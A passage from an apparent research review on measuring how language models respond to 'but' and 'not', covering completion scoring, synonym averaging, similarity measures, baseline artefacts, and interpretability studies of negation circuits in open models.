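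The probability of a word with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a model gives the first half of "atrocious" a probability of 0.02 and the second half 0.9 given the first, the word has a probability of 0.018. Researchers often average the log-probabilities over the tokens so that long answers don't score lower because of their length, but the result is no longer the word's probability and shouldn't be added to the probabilities of other words. In this example, averaging and then converting back from logs would give 0.134 instead of 0.018, making "atrocious" look more likely than "bad".

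Scoring only the first token saves time, but it can conflate different words. Zheng and Shani did this when assigning tokens to concepts, and "care" ended up linked to "carelessness" and "careening". For the cafe prompts, it could make the scores useless. If a tokenizer splits both "inedible" and "incredible" after "in", their first tokens are identical, so a complaint and praise get the same score.

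*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a string from its prefix probability, which is the total probability of all texts that begin with it. The probability of the token "good" is a prefix probability, so it includes the probability of "good for nothing". A list of completions therefore shouldn't contain both "bad" and "bad enough to send back", because summing their probabilities would count the longer phrase twice.

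The hardest completion to score is "not good". If the model continues "but the food is" with "not", a list of single adjectives misses the judgment. The experimenter can add the two-token phrase "not good" to the unfavourable list, or sample whole continuations and sort them by meaning. Sampling catches wordings the experimenter didn't anticipate, but its estimates are noisier.

### Choosing the list

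Words are synonyms only in a context. Shani and colleagues observed that "snow" and "blizzard" are interchangeable as reasons for missing a holiday at home, but not in "I love eating ___ cones". Similarly, "poor" is a synonym of "bad" when it describes food but not when it describes a customer.

Ivan, Ramisch and Nasr (2025), in *Evaluating Pretrained Causal Language Models for Synonymy*, tested whether models detect such differences. One of their sentences was "She plays the character of a factory worker", in which "role" can replace "character" but "quality", a synonym in another sense, cannot. Three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters gave the sentence with the right synonym a higher probability 83.5% to 85% of the time. They did much worse without a context, preferring statements such as "Character is a synonym of role" to ten versions with random nouns in 28.5% to 72.5% of cases. They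 were also poor at producing synonyms on request, often repeating a word from the sentence instead.

So the models could use synonyms appropriately in a sentence without being good at listing them. The study covered only nouns, and much larger models would probably do better, but the result is still a reason to check a model's list of synonyms before using it.

Synonym dictionaries also need checking. Ivan and colleagues first selected synonyms automatically from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. People chose the intended word only 76% of the time with these synonyms, compared with 89% when the synonyms were selected by hand. Iyer and colleagues' synonyms for "cake" included "pie" and "cookie", which are related but different foods.

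Grouping words automatically by similarity could put opposites together. Shani and colleagues' clusters put "dad" with "mom" and "mother", which is reasonable for predicting who attends a parent-teacher conference. But "good" and "bad" also appear in similar sentences, and grouping them would erase the difference that the experiment measures. One of the two methods in Zhang and colleagues has this risk because it keeps any candidate whose activations are close enough to those of the original word.

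They also asked a model which candidates could replace the word without changing the sentence's meaning. Zheng and Shani used a similar judge. For "safety" in the sun example, it kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" out of 43 candidates and rejected "security", which it had accepted in most other sentences. Rejecting "security" seems right, but keeping "prevention" seems wrong, because "sun prevention" is hardly idiomatic English. A sensible compromise is for a model to propose candidates and for people to judge them in the actual prompts.

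The people judging should not know the model's scores, and the experimenter should fix the lists before running the test. Otherwise, it is easy to find a reason to drop any synonym whose score moved in the wrong direction. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), for example, groups phrases by a rule fixed in advance and keeps unmatched probability as a separate category. Candidates taken from the model's own predictions should come from prompts outside the test, with "and", "but" and "not" equally represented. Choosing only words that are common after "but" would build an effect of "but" into the score.

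The favourable and unfavourable lists should also match in length and strength. "Good, great, excellent" and "bad, awful, terrible" are a reasonable start, but summing over each list hides any movement from "terrible" to "bad". As a control, the experimenter can score lists of random adjectives of the same size. If "but" shifts these as much as the real lists, the shift has little to do with good and bad food. Zhang and colleagues used a similar control in training. Giving the concept target more weight brought the models closer to human judgments of similarity when the sets contained real synonyms, but eventually made them worse when the sets were random.

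### Averaging over words in the prompt

The experimenter can also replace "but" with "yet" or "however", calculate the shift in D for each connective against a suitable baseline, and average the shifts. Adding probabilities across connectives would be meaningless, because each connective needs a separate run of the model and the prompts aren't alternative outcomes of one prediction.

Averaging over synonyms reduces effects specific to one word, such as its spelling, frequency or register ("yet" is more literary than "but"). If these effects are independent and about equally large, averaging over four connectives halves their typical size. Effects that the connectives share remain, so if most of them are formal words, the average still includes an effect of formality.

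Connectives also differ in grammar and have other uses, as the following prompts show.

| Connective | Prompt | Baseline | Another use of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| but | "The waiters are friendly, but the food is" | "and" | "everything but the soup" |
| yet | "The waiters are friendly, yet the food is" | "and" | "the soup is not ready yet" |
| however | "The waiters are friendly. However, the food is" | "Also" | "however good the soup is" |
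| although | "Although the waiters are friendly, the food is" | no neutral one | none that is common |

"Although" comes before the first clause, so it signals a contrast before the model processes the words about the waiters. "Because" would fit the same position but adds a cause. Moving "although" to the middle of the sentence fixes the order but puts the food in a subordinate clause. "However" usually begins a new sentence. An average over all four therefore mixes contrast with differences in sentence structure, so it is better to leave out "although" or report it separately.

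The other meanings of "but" and "yet" matter less for completions, because the prompts make the intended sense clear. They could matter more inside the model, where an activation for "but" might partly reflect the meaning "except". "Yet" is riskier because it often follows "not", so a model might associate the two words for reasons unrelated to contrast.

Similar problems arise with negation. "Never friendly" is about frequency, "hardly friendly" is weaker than "not friendly", and "unfriendly" is stronger. "Isn't" is the closest substitute for "is not", though it changes the register and the number of tokens.

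### Reporting results with and without averaging

An average over synonyms may not describe any of them. If the shifts are −1.6 for "but", −1.4 for "however" and 0 for "although", the mean is −1.0, which is wrong for all three. The zero shift for "although" is probably more informative than the mean. *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* found its largest effects for "but", the most common contrastive word, so averaging in other connectives may make contrast look weaker than it is for "but".

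A study should report its main result in four versions: with single words throughout, with only the completions combined, with only the prompt words averaged, and with both. Reporting each connective's shift separately and repeating the analysis with one synonym left out at a time would show whether a single word is responsible for the result. These checks matter even more for comparisons between "but" and "not", because averaging can also raise the measured similarity of their effects.

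Extra synonyms don't provide extra independent evidence, because ten connectives in one sentence about waiters still test only one sentence. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026) faced a similar issue with 100 separately trained models and 512 test strings of each type. The models were the independent units, so it averaged over the strings first and then calculated confidence intervals across models. In a study of one model, the independent units are the sentences, so the experimenter should average over synonyms within each sentence and then calculate the uncertainty across sentences.

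## Comparing the effect of "but" with the effect of "not"

The score D measures only the balance between favourable and unfavourable words. "But" and "not" could lower D by the same amount and still have different effects on the model's other predictions. For example, "but" might make "only" more likely (as in "only average"), and "not" might make "even" more likely (as in "even worse"). A fuller comparison uses the change in every token's score.

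### The shift over the whole vocabulary

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, define the centred log-probability of a token w as

L(w) = log p(w) − (1/V) Σ log p(w′)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the sum runs over all of them. Subtracting the mean leaves each token's standing relative to the rest. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that centring the logits gives the same numbers, so an experimenter can start from either.

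The shift for "but" is L after "The waiters are friendly, but the food is" minus L after the baseline prompt, "The waiters are friendly, and the food is". The shift for "not" is L after "The waiters are not friendly, and the food is" minus L after the same baseline. Each shift is a list of V numbers.

A shift in log-probability can reveal an effect that the top completion does not show. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) used this measure to study internal vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating into French. Adding the French translation vector did not make the model translate "wolf" correctly, but it made the right answer, "loup", more likely.

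### Three measures of similarity

The most common measure is the cosine similarity of the two shifts, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ u(w)v(w) / √(Σ u(w)² × Σ v(w)²)

The cosine between two centred shifts is 1 if they change all tokens in the same proportions, −1 if they change the tokens in opposite ways, and 0 if there is no overall relation. Because the numbers in a centred shift add up to zero, the cosine equals the Pearson correlation across tokens. It ignores size, so a small shift can have a cosine of 1 with a much larger one.

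The cosine also weights all tokens equally, so "delicious" counts no more than a fragment of computer code. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, found that most tokens have negligible probability and logits that form a bell-shaped distribution, while a few tokens with much higher logits hold most of the probability. The cosine therefore mostly compares logit changes for tokens that the model would almost never produce.

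A real effect on a few words can get lost among all the other words. Biologists have the same problem when they switch a gene on or off and record the changes in thousands of others. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) took the cells with one change that had a weak effect and split them into two halves. They found almost no correlation between the effects measured in the two halves, but close agreement over the five genes that the change really affected.

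An experimenter can weight the tokens by their probability or keep only the most likely ones. Golowich and colleagues kept 50 tokens in a related analysis and got similar results with 200. The experimenter should choose tokens by their average probability over all the prompts, since keeping those that respond most to "but" would bias the comparison.

The shifts need centring again once only some words are kept, as *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) points out for any subset of a distribution. Suppose the experimenter keeps four adjectives, and "but" shifts them by (3, 3, 1, 1) while "not" shifts them by (1, 1, 3, 3). The cosine is 0.6, because both words make all four adjectives more likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Subtracting the mean shift of 2 gives (1, 1, −1, −1) for "but" and (−1, −1, 1, 1) for "not". The cosine is now −1, because the two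 words have opposite effects on how likely the adjectives are relative to one another.

Rank correlation ranks the tokens' shifts from largest fall to largest rise, then correlates the ranks. One extreme token can't dominate the result. But over a whole vocabulary, the result depends even more on the many improbable tokens, so rank correlation works better on a short list of plausible completions.

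The third measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two distributions themselves rather than the shifts. If p is the distribution after "but" and q the one after "not", the divergence is Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it gives more weight to words that are more probable after "but". It can lead to the opposite conclusion from the cosine, as in this example, where "good" and "bad" are the only possible completions and each has a baseline probability of 0.50.

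| Probability of "good" after "but" | Probability of "good" after "not" | Cosine of the shifts | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | −1 | 0.0008 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.31 |

In the first row, "but" and "not" have tiny effects in opposite directions, and the divergence is close to zero. In the second, both words make "good" less likely, but "not" has a much stronger effect. A low divergence is therefore uninformative unless at least one word has moved the distribution far from the baseline.

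Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, use an approximation that explains the disagreement. For distributions that are close together, the divergence is about half the variance of log p(w) − log q(w). With a shared baseline, that difference equals the "but" shift minus the "not" shift, apart from a constant, so

divergence ≈ ½ [Var(u) + Var(v) − 2 Cov(u, v)]

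The covariance reflects whether the shifts agree, and the variances reflect their sizes. The approximation is poor for large effects. In the second row, it gives 0.40, but the exact value is 0.31, or 0.23 with p and q swapped.

The best main measure is probably a probability-weighted cosine, reported with the size of each shift. The divergence helps check whether the resemblance involves words the model might actually produce.

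### What a high similarity can show

A high cosine on the waiters prompts would show only that "but" and "not" lead to similar completions, which is the weakest of the three kinds of sharing. Any competent model should score high, whatever its mechanisms, because both words make a completion about bad food more likely.

Different steering vectors, which experimenters add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can produce similar outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed two vectors for each of five traits, such as formality, in two models. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. They attribute this to the later layers barely responding to many directions in activation space, so vectors can differ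 along those directions without changing the output.

The argument is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Two vectors that did nothing would also count as equivalent. One of the two methods, principal component analysis, leaves a vector's sign arbitrary, which makes the cosine of −0.54 less remarkable. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar result in three models, where vectors from two families of methods had cosines within 0.04 of zero but comparable effects on behaviour.

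Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation turns one model's internal vectors into the other's. This is only an analogy for two words in one model, but it is another reason not to infer internal similarity from completions. Testing for internal similarity requires a separate comparison of internal directions, like the ones Nguyen and colleagues computed for negation in several languages.

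The prompt with both words is a stricter test. If D is 2 for "friendly, and" and −2 with either word alone, adding the two shifts of −4 gives −6 for "not friendly, but", whereas reversing the sign twice gives 2.

The shifts for "but" and "not" could plausibly add together. Oyama and colleagues studied two other changes to a prompt, repeating it and adding "Let's think step by step". Across 552 models, the sum of the two separate shifts predicted the combined shift with a median relative error of 6.2%. They divided the error by a quantity that included each model's distance from the average model, so the error might be larger relative to the shift alone. If the shifts for "but" and "not" also add, a high cosine between them reflects a general push towards unfavourable words rather than a reversal.

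### How averaging raises the similarity

Averaging over synonyms in the prompt can double or triple the cosine without any change in the model. To see why, suppose each word's shift is the sum of three parts: one common to both classes of word, with squared length 1; one specific to its class, also with squared length 1; and one specific to the word, with squared length 4. Any two different parts are orthogonal, so the cosine between them is zero.

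A single word's shift has a squared length of 6, with 1 from the common part, 1 from the class part and 4 from the rest. A "but" word and a "not" word overlap only in the common part, so their cosine is 1/6, or 0.17. Two "but" words, such as "but" and "yet", also overlap in the class part, so their cosine is 2/6, or 0.33.

Averaging over n words leaves the common and class parts unchanged but divides the squared length of the word-specific part by n. The similarities become

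between classes: 1 / (2 + 4/n)

within a class: 2 / (2 + 4/n)

The within-class figure compares two averages that have no words in common.

| Words averaged on each side | Between "but" words and "not" words | Within a class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Two studies of the same model could therefore report 0.17 and 0.33 only because the second averaged over four words. The raw figure means little without the number of synonyms and the within-class similarity. The ratio stays at 0.5 because half of what the words in one class have in common is also shared by the other class.

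If the two sides have different numbers of words, the divisor is the geometric mean of the two within-class figures. With four "but" words and only "not", the between-class cosine is 0.24. The within-class figures are 0.67 and 0.33, with a geometric mean of 0.47, so the ratio is again 0.5. Measuring the within-class figure for negation still requires a second negative word, such as "never". Measuring the figure for averages of four connectives would require two separate groups of four, and English hardly has eight good connectives. The Spearman–Brown formula can instead extrapolate from pairs of single words. If r is the similarity between single words, the similarity between two averages of n words each is nr / [1 + (n − 1)r], which turns 0.33 into 0.67 for n = 4. The formula assumes that the word-specific parts are unrelated, which isn't quite true of "yet" and "however", since both are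 rather formal.

*Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (Huang, 2026) shows the same rise in real data. Huang examined attempts to switch off genes that were already inactive, which should have had no effect. The correlation between the two halves of the sample rose from 0.08 to 0.24 as the number of cells in each half rose from 23 to 92. The signal the halves shared stayed almost constant, and averaging over more cells only reduced the noise.

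The shared signal came from peculiarities of a few ancestor cells whose descendants were in both halves, not from the genes. Between 96% and 100% of these ineffective changes seemed to act in the same direction in both halves. When the halves had no ancestors in common, the figure was 48% to 55%, about what chance would give.

Shared sentence frames could cause the same mistake. If "but" and "yet" appear in the same fifty sentences, the peculiarities of those sentences raise the within-class similarity. Each comparison, within or between classes, should therefore use different frames for the two words.

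Published figures for within-class similarity are rare, and none seems to concern completions. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the representation of "X" from that of "not X" in a model that matches text with images. The mean cosine between the differences for two concepts was 0.62. If the effects of "not" on different concepts are only that similar, a cosine of 0.4 between the effects of "but" and "not" might be high.

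Some measures of within-class similarity are biased upward when the class is small. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) takes the mean cosine between each shift and the average of all the shifts. Because that average includes the shift being compared, n unrelated shifts of equal length would score 1/√n instead of 0. The bias is small for hundreds of cells, but four unrelated connectives would score 0.5. Comparing each connective's shift with the average of the others avoids this.

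### The shared baseline

The shifts for "but" and "not" defined above both subtract the scores for "The waiters are friendly, and the food is", and this shared subtraction alone can make the shifts for unrelated words look similar.

A model gives the same probabilities each time it reads a prompt, so the noise here comes from quirks of wording. For example, the baseline might make "delicious" unusually likely because it resembles a common phrase in restaurant reviews. Subtracting the baseline would then make "delicious" appear less likely after both "but" and "not", even if neither word had that effect.

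Let A, B and N be the scores for the baseline, "but" and "not", and suppose they are unrelated and have the same variance, σ². The shifts B − A and N − A each have a variance of 2σ², and their covariance is σ² because A appears in both. Their correlation is therefore σ² / (2σ²) = 0.5.

Averaging over synonyms increases the spurious correlation if the baseline stays the same. With four words on each side, the variance of each shift falls to σ²/4 + σ² = 1.25σ². The covariance is still σ², so the correlation rises to 0.8. The within-class comparison doesn't help either, because two unrelated "but" words with the same baseline have the same spurious similarity. The ratio of the two similarities would be 1, and the experimenter would conclude that the model treats contrast and negation identically.

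The experimenter can avoid this problem by using separate baselines. This involves dividing the frames at random into two groups and measuring the "but" shift in one and the "not" shift in the other, each against its own group's baseline. The experimenter then averages each shift over its group and compares the two averages. Repeating this for many random divisions makes use of all the frames. The frames all need to lead readers to expect the same judgment, or their shifts can cancel out when averaged.

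Averaging the baseline over several neutral wordings also reduces the spurious correlation. For single words, averaging over m unrelated wordings reduces it to 1/(m + 1), or 0.10 for nine wordings.

Measuring the effect of "not" in the prompts with "but" would not fix the comparison, because both shifts would use the scores for "friendly, but". The "not" shift would be "not friendly, but" minus "friendly, but", while the "but" shift is "friendly, but" minus "friendly, and". Since the shared scores have opposite signs, the two shifts would have a correlation of −0.5 even if the words were unrelated.

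A baseline can also be unusual in a way that averaging doesn't remove. Mejia and colleagues tested an uninformative prediction, that every gene change has the average effect of all of them. This prediction seemed more accurate when the control cells differed more, systematically, from all the treated cells. The correlation between that difference and the apparent accuracy was 0.63 in one real dataset and 0.58 in another. The prediction also seemed more accurate when there were fewer control cells. In the waiters prompts, "and" might be a similarly unusual baseline. If so, replacing it with almost any other connective would have a similar effect.

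They recommended measuring each effect from the average of all the treated cells instead. For prompts, that would mean subtracting the average over many connectives and modifiers. A small set would create the opposite error, because the effects of k unrelated words, measured from their own average, have a correlation of −1/(k − 1). This correlation is −0.11 for ten words and always −1 when the set contains only "but" and "not".

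### Comparison words

Testing words that express neither contrast nor negation shows how much similarity to expect from the baseline and from changing the prompt at all.

| Comparison word | Prompt | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| plus | "The waiters are friendly, plus the food is" | the loss of "and" |
| because | "The waiters are friendly because the food is" | a connective that relates the clauses without contrast |
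| very | "The waiters are very friendly, and the food is" | an extra word before "friendly" |
| rude | "The waiters are rude, and the food is" | a bad first impression without "but" or "not" |

"And" can also be a comparison word if "plus" is the baseline. "Because" is suitable in sentences about friendly waiters, since good food might explain their mood, but not in sentences about cheap cafes. "Bad" is a likely next word after "The cafe is cheap because the food is", and "but" is likely to have the same effect.

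The cosine between "but" and "not" should be clearly higher than those between "but" and "because" and between "not" and "very". "Rude" is a harder comparison, because if it is as similar to "but" as "not" is, the similarity between "but" and "not" may reflect only a prediction of bad food.

These comparisons provide a lower reference point, and within-class similarity provides an upper one. Suppose the cosine is 0.45 between "but" and "not", 0.35 between "but" and "because", and 0.65 within each class. The simple ratio is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. But if any change of word produces a cosine of 0.35, the similarity between "but" and "not" is only 0.10 above that baseline, which is a third of the 0.30 difference between the baseline and within-class similarity. This calculation assumes shifts of roughly equal length, so the original cosines are worth reporting as well.

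### Shuffled labels and sentence frames

If tokens varied independently, even a cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance. With 100,000 tokens, two random shifts would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. But the probabilities of related tokens, such as "good" and "great", rise and fall together. Golowich and colleagues found that relatively few patterns can approximate a model's log-probabilities across many prompts and continuations. They could also generate a sensible continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs on nonsensical prompts. This suggests that unrelated shifts often overlap. If the shifts effectively varied in only 25 independent ways, chance cosines of about 0.2 would be common.

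Shuffling the labels gives a better estimate of chance. *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026) had a similar problem because it used the same baseline to calculate both of the quantities it correlated. It pooled each participant's measurements from two conditions, then repeatedly divided them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculated the correlation. The average over these divisions showed how much correlation the method produced by itself.

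For the waiters prompts, the experimenter can randomly swap the labels "but" and "and" within each frame, and do the same for "not" and its baseline. Each swap reverses the sign of that frame's shift. With separate baselines, the shuffled cosines should centre on zero, and their spread shows how large a cosine can arise by chance. If the two shifts share a baseline, shuffling all three labels gives cosines centred near 0.5, which reveals the error introduced by sharing it.

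The experimenter also needs an interval for the real cosine and can get one with a bootstrap. This means drawing a new set of sentence frames at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the cosine, perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each frame should keep all its connectives and negative words when drawn. Oyama and colleagues used the same method but resampled models instead of frames.

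If the experimenter resamples the frames before dividing them, copies of the same frame can end up on opposite sides of a comparison. That frame's quirks then affect both shifts, which brings back the shared baseline. The experimenter should therefore divide the frames first and then resample within each group.

### No direct comparison so far

No published experiment or forum post appears to have directly compared completions after "but" with completions after negation, with or without averaging over synonyms. Separate studies of the two words can't replace that comparison, because they use different models and prompts, and usually different scores.

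The closest thing to a direct link is a pair of automatic labels for one feature of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues models' internal features. The feature was found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the feature as marking contrast between concepts or actions, while GPT-4o mini labelled it as marking negation or qualification, often in contrasting statements. Such labels are guesses based on examples of text in which the feature is active, and phrases like "not tea but coffee" could have prompted both. They don't show whether "but" and "not" change the model's completions in similar ways.

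## What is known about how models compute negation

Several recent studies trace what a model computes between the word "not" and the completion. In the most detailed one, Zhou and colleagues used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and found that a model can process the negation correctly and still produce the wrong completion.

### How a wrong completion can hide correct processing

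Zhou and colleagues put each of 162 questions into four sentence frames, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained "not" and the other usually contained "indeed". They ran the pairs through six open base models, which have roughly 7 billion parameters each and are trained only to predict text.

Each pair has two candidate answers. One, y₊, is right for the affirmative prompt ("frog"), and the other, y₋, is right for the negated prompt ("dog"). For a prompt P, let Δ(P) be the logit of y₋ minus the logit of y₊. If P₊ is the affirmative prompt and P₋ the negated one, then

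accuracy on negated prompts = share of pairs with Δ(P₋) > 0

sensitivity = share of pairs with Δ(P₋) > Δ(P₊)

Suppose the logit of "frog" is 6 higher than the logit of "dog" after "indeed an amphibian", but only 1 higher after "not an amphibian". "Frog" is then about 400 times as probable as "dog" after the first phrase and less than 3 times as probable after the second. The pair counts towards sensitivity because "not" moved the model towards "dog", but it doesn't count towards accuracy because "frog" is still more probable.

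| Model | Accuracy, affirmative (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, with late attention disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

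On the negated prompts, the models chose the right answer at about the rate expected by chance, even though "not" nearly always shifted them in the right direction. This is possible because a model's logits are roughly the sum of its layers' contributions. If one component adds 5 to the logit of "dog" in response to "not an amphibian", and others add 6 to the logit of "frog" because frogs and amphibians often appear together in text, the model will output "frog". An experimenter who looked only at the completion would conclude that "not" had no effect.

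Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, found a similar gap in older models. A probe could detect "not" in the last layer with 98% accuracy. But a probe trained to tell true affirmative statements from false ones classified fewer than 30% of negated statements correctly, because it tended to give a statement and its negation the same label.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure. It counts a tiny shift as much as a large one, and "frog" starts so far ahead that anything weakening its link with "amphibian" would count as a response to negation. "Possibly an amphibian" might have the same effect. "Indeed" could also inflate the result by making "frog" more likely in the affirmative prompt. Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with arbitrary words 500 times, and the average shift was never as large as with the real answers. This control rules out a shift that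 affects all words alike, but not a general weakening of "frog".

They also repeated the test with several right and wrong answers for each prompt and averaged the logits. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, to between 53% and 64%, and sensitivity was at least 97%. Scoring a single word had somewhat understated the models' accuracy, but it had not caused the gap.

### What late attention does

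To find out what was overriding the negation, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads in the later layers. In those heads, they let each token attend only to itself and to an uninformative marker at the start of the text, so the heads could no longer bring in information from other words. In ordinary runs, the last token of the prompt already gives these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention, so the change should disturb the model less than deleting the heads.

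The last column of the table gives the accuracy after they disabled attention from the best starting layer onwards. Accuracy rose in all six models. The best starting layer was always past the halfway point, for example layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1, and disabling attention from there left accuracy on affirmative prompts close to normal. They concluded that some attention heads in late layers follow a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian" whether or not "not" comes before it.

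The evidence for a shortcut is good, but the paper's claim that it causes the models' poor accuracy in general is too strong. Disabling late attention removed only 18% to 38% of the errors on negated prompts, depending on the model. These figures may be slightly high, since the best layer was chosen using the same prompts. With late attention disabled, the wrong answer still ranked above the right one on about a third of the negated prompts.

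The training history of OLMo-2 also suggests a shortcut. Across the checkpoints released from its training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off. Random guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the fall suggests that the model learned which words go together before it learned to override those associations when a prompt contained "not", although it was sensitive to negation from an early stage.

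### From "not" to the answer

A model could compute "an animal that is not an amphibian" in two obvious ways. It could score animals in general and then lower the scores of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or, in what they call construction, it could first form a representation of "not an amphibian" that then raises the scores of animals such as dogs and birds. They traced the negation through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to see which method models use.

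First, attention copies information about "not" onto the phrase it negates (Y). A simple classifier was trained to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones using the activations at the last token of Y ("amphibian"), reduced to two dimensions. By layer 4, it was almost perfect on prompts outside its training set. Because the affirmative prompts contain "indeed", the classifier could partly have been detecting that word instead of negation. Either way, the token for "amphibian" carries information about the word before it this early in the model.

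Researchers had found such traces of "not" in older models too. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) used a probe to predict from the activations of one random word whether the sentence contained "not". At equal distances from "not", the probe was 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate with words inside the scope of the negation, meaning the part of the sentence whose truth value it reverses. When they probed for "house", "often" and "wrote" instead, accuracy was 3.3 to 5.5 points higher with words in the same clause. The models probably spread information about any word through its clause, so a trace of "not" in a nearby word's activations is not evidence that the model has applied the negation to that word.

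For the second step, Zhou and colleagues therefore used causal interventions, disabling attention at the last token of the prompt in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama-3.1, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14, rose around layer 17, where the shortcut heads are, and hardly changed in much later layers. Replacing the attention outputs with those from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers. Handling the negation thus requires something that attention brings to the last token around layer 14.

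Researchers interpreted the model's activations with the logit lens, which compares an activation with the stored vectors for the words in the vocabulary. This shows which words the activation would promote or suppress if it went straight to the output. The middle layers promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". These words fit the construction account, since they describe what is left once the negated phrase is excluded.

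The same layers also suppress words related to Y, such as "Europeans" and "european" when the negated phrase concerns Europe. The paper found signs of construction in more than 80% of prompts and signs of suppression in more than 30%, and both were most common at layer 14. It concluded that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

In the last step, feed-forward networks at roughly layers 17 to 25 turn this information into an answer. The evidence for this step is thinner. Zhou and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that promoted the right answer more strongly in the negated prompt than in the affirmative one. They inspected about 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 they could interpret, from 8 of the prompts. One of them promotes "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. Another, from a prompt about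 things that are not biodegradable, promotes "plastic" but also "litter" and "cleanup", so it may represent the topic of waste rather than the negation.

### Limits of labelling by another model

The figures of 80% and 30% depend on the judgment of another language model, gpt-oss-120b. For each negated prompt, Zhou and colleagues gave it the ten most promoted words from each of nine layers and asked which were related to "not Y". They counted a prompt as showing construction if at least one layer had a related word.

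That makes 90 chances per prompt. If the labelling model wrongly accepted just 2% of unrelated words, and its mistakes were independent, about 84% of prompts would appear to show construction by chance. Its instructions were to leave out doubtful cases, but the worked example in them was doubtful. The example counted "commercial" as evidence for "not biodegradable" on the grounds that commercial things could be unnatural.

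The evidence peaks at layer 14, where disabling attention also does the most damage. Random mistakes would not explain this agreement, which supports construction better than the 80% figure does. But the peak could come from words that are merely related to the topic. "Solid" is related to "gas" with or without a "not", and the labelling covered only negated prompts. Labelling the affirmative prompts too would have shown how often "solid" appears after "indeed a gas".

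The comparison between 80% and 30% is also unreliable. The entries at the bottom of a logit lens list are often fragments that nobody can interpret, so the labelling could miss cases where a model suppresses Y.

### Negated questions about facts

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in Gemma 3-12B. To trace the negation, they used cases where the model had correctly switched to another answer, such as "Paris". They replaced the information that attention carries along one path with the corresponding information from the question without "not", and measured how much this reversed the change in preference between "Madrid" and "Paris".

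Replacing what "not" sends directly to the last token undid only 1.3% of the change. The main route went through the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of"). "Not" affected these words most at layers 8 to 11, where replacing what it sends to them undid 15% of the change. These words affected the last token most at layers 22 to 25, where replacing what they send to it undid 22%.

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, also reports that negation first merges with information about the relation, such as "is the capital of", and then reaches the last token in the middle-to-late layers. The study concludes that the models don't compute an answer first and then flip it at the end.

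The word "not" changes the activations at the last token in much the same way across questions. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that the changes for individual questions had an average cosine of 0.85 with their mean. When they subtracted this mean direction at layer 24, the model returned to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the intervention. The same test at layer 24 had a weaker effect in Qwen3.5-9B and almost none in Llama 3.1-8B, probably because it was the wrong layer for Llama, where the effect peaked at layer 13. Nguyen and colleagues found that negation directions also carry over between languages.

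Some heads in the later layers then attend less to the word that identifies the original answer. One head in layer 31 gave "Spain" and similar words 36% of its attention in the ordinary questions but only 9% in the negated ones. *How Language Models Compute Negation* also reports less attention to the subject of the question. At the same time, certain neurons (individual units of a feed-forward network) in the later layers promote another answer of the right kind.

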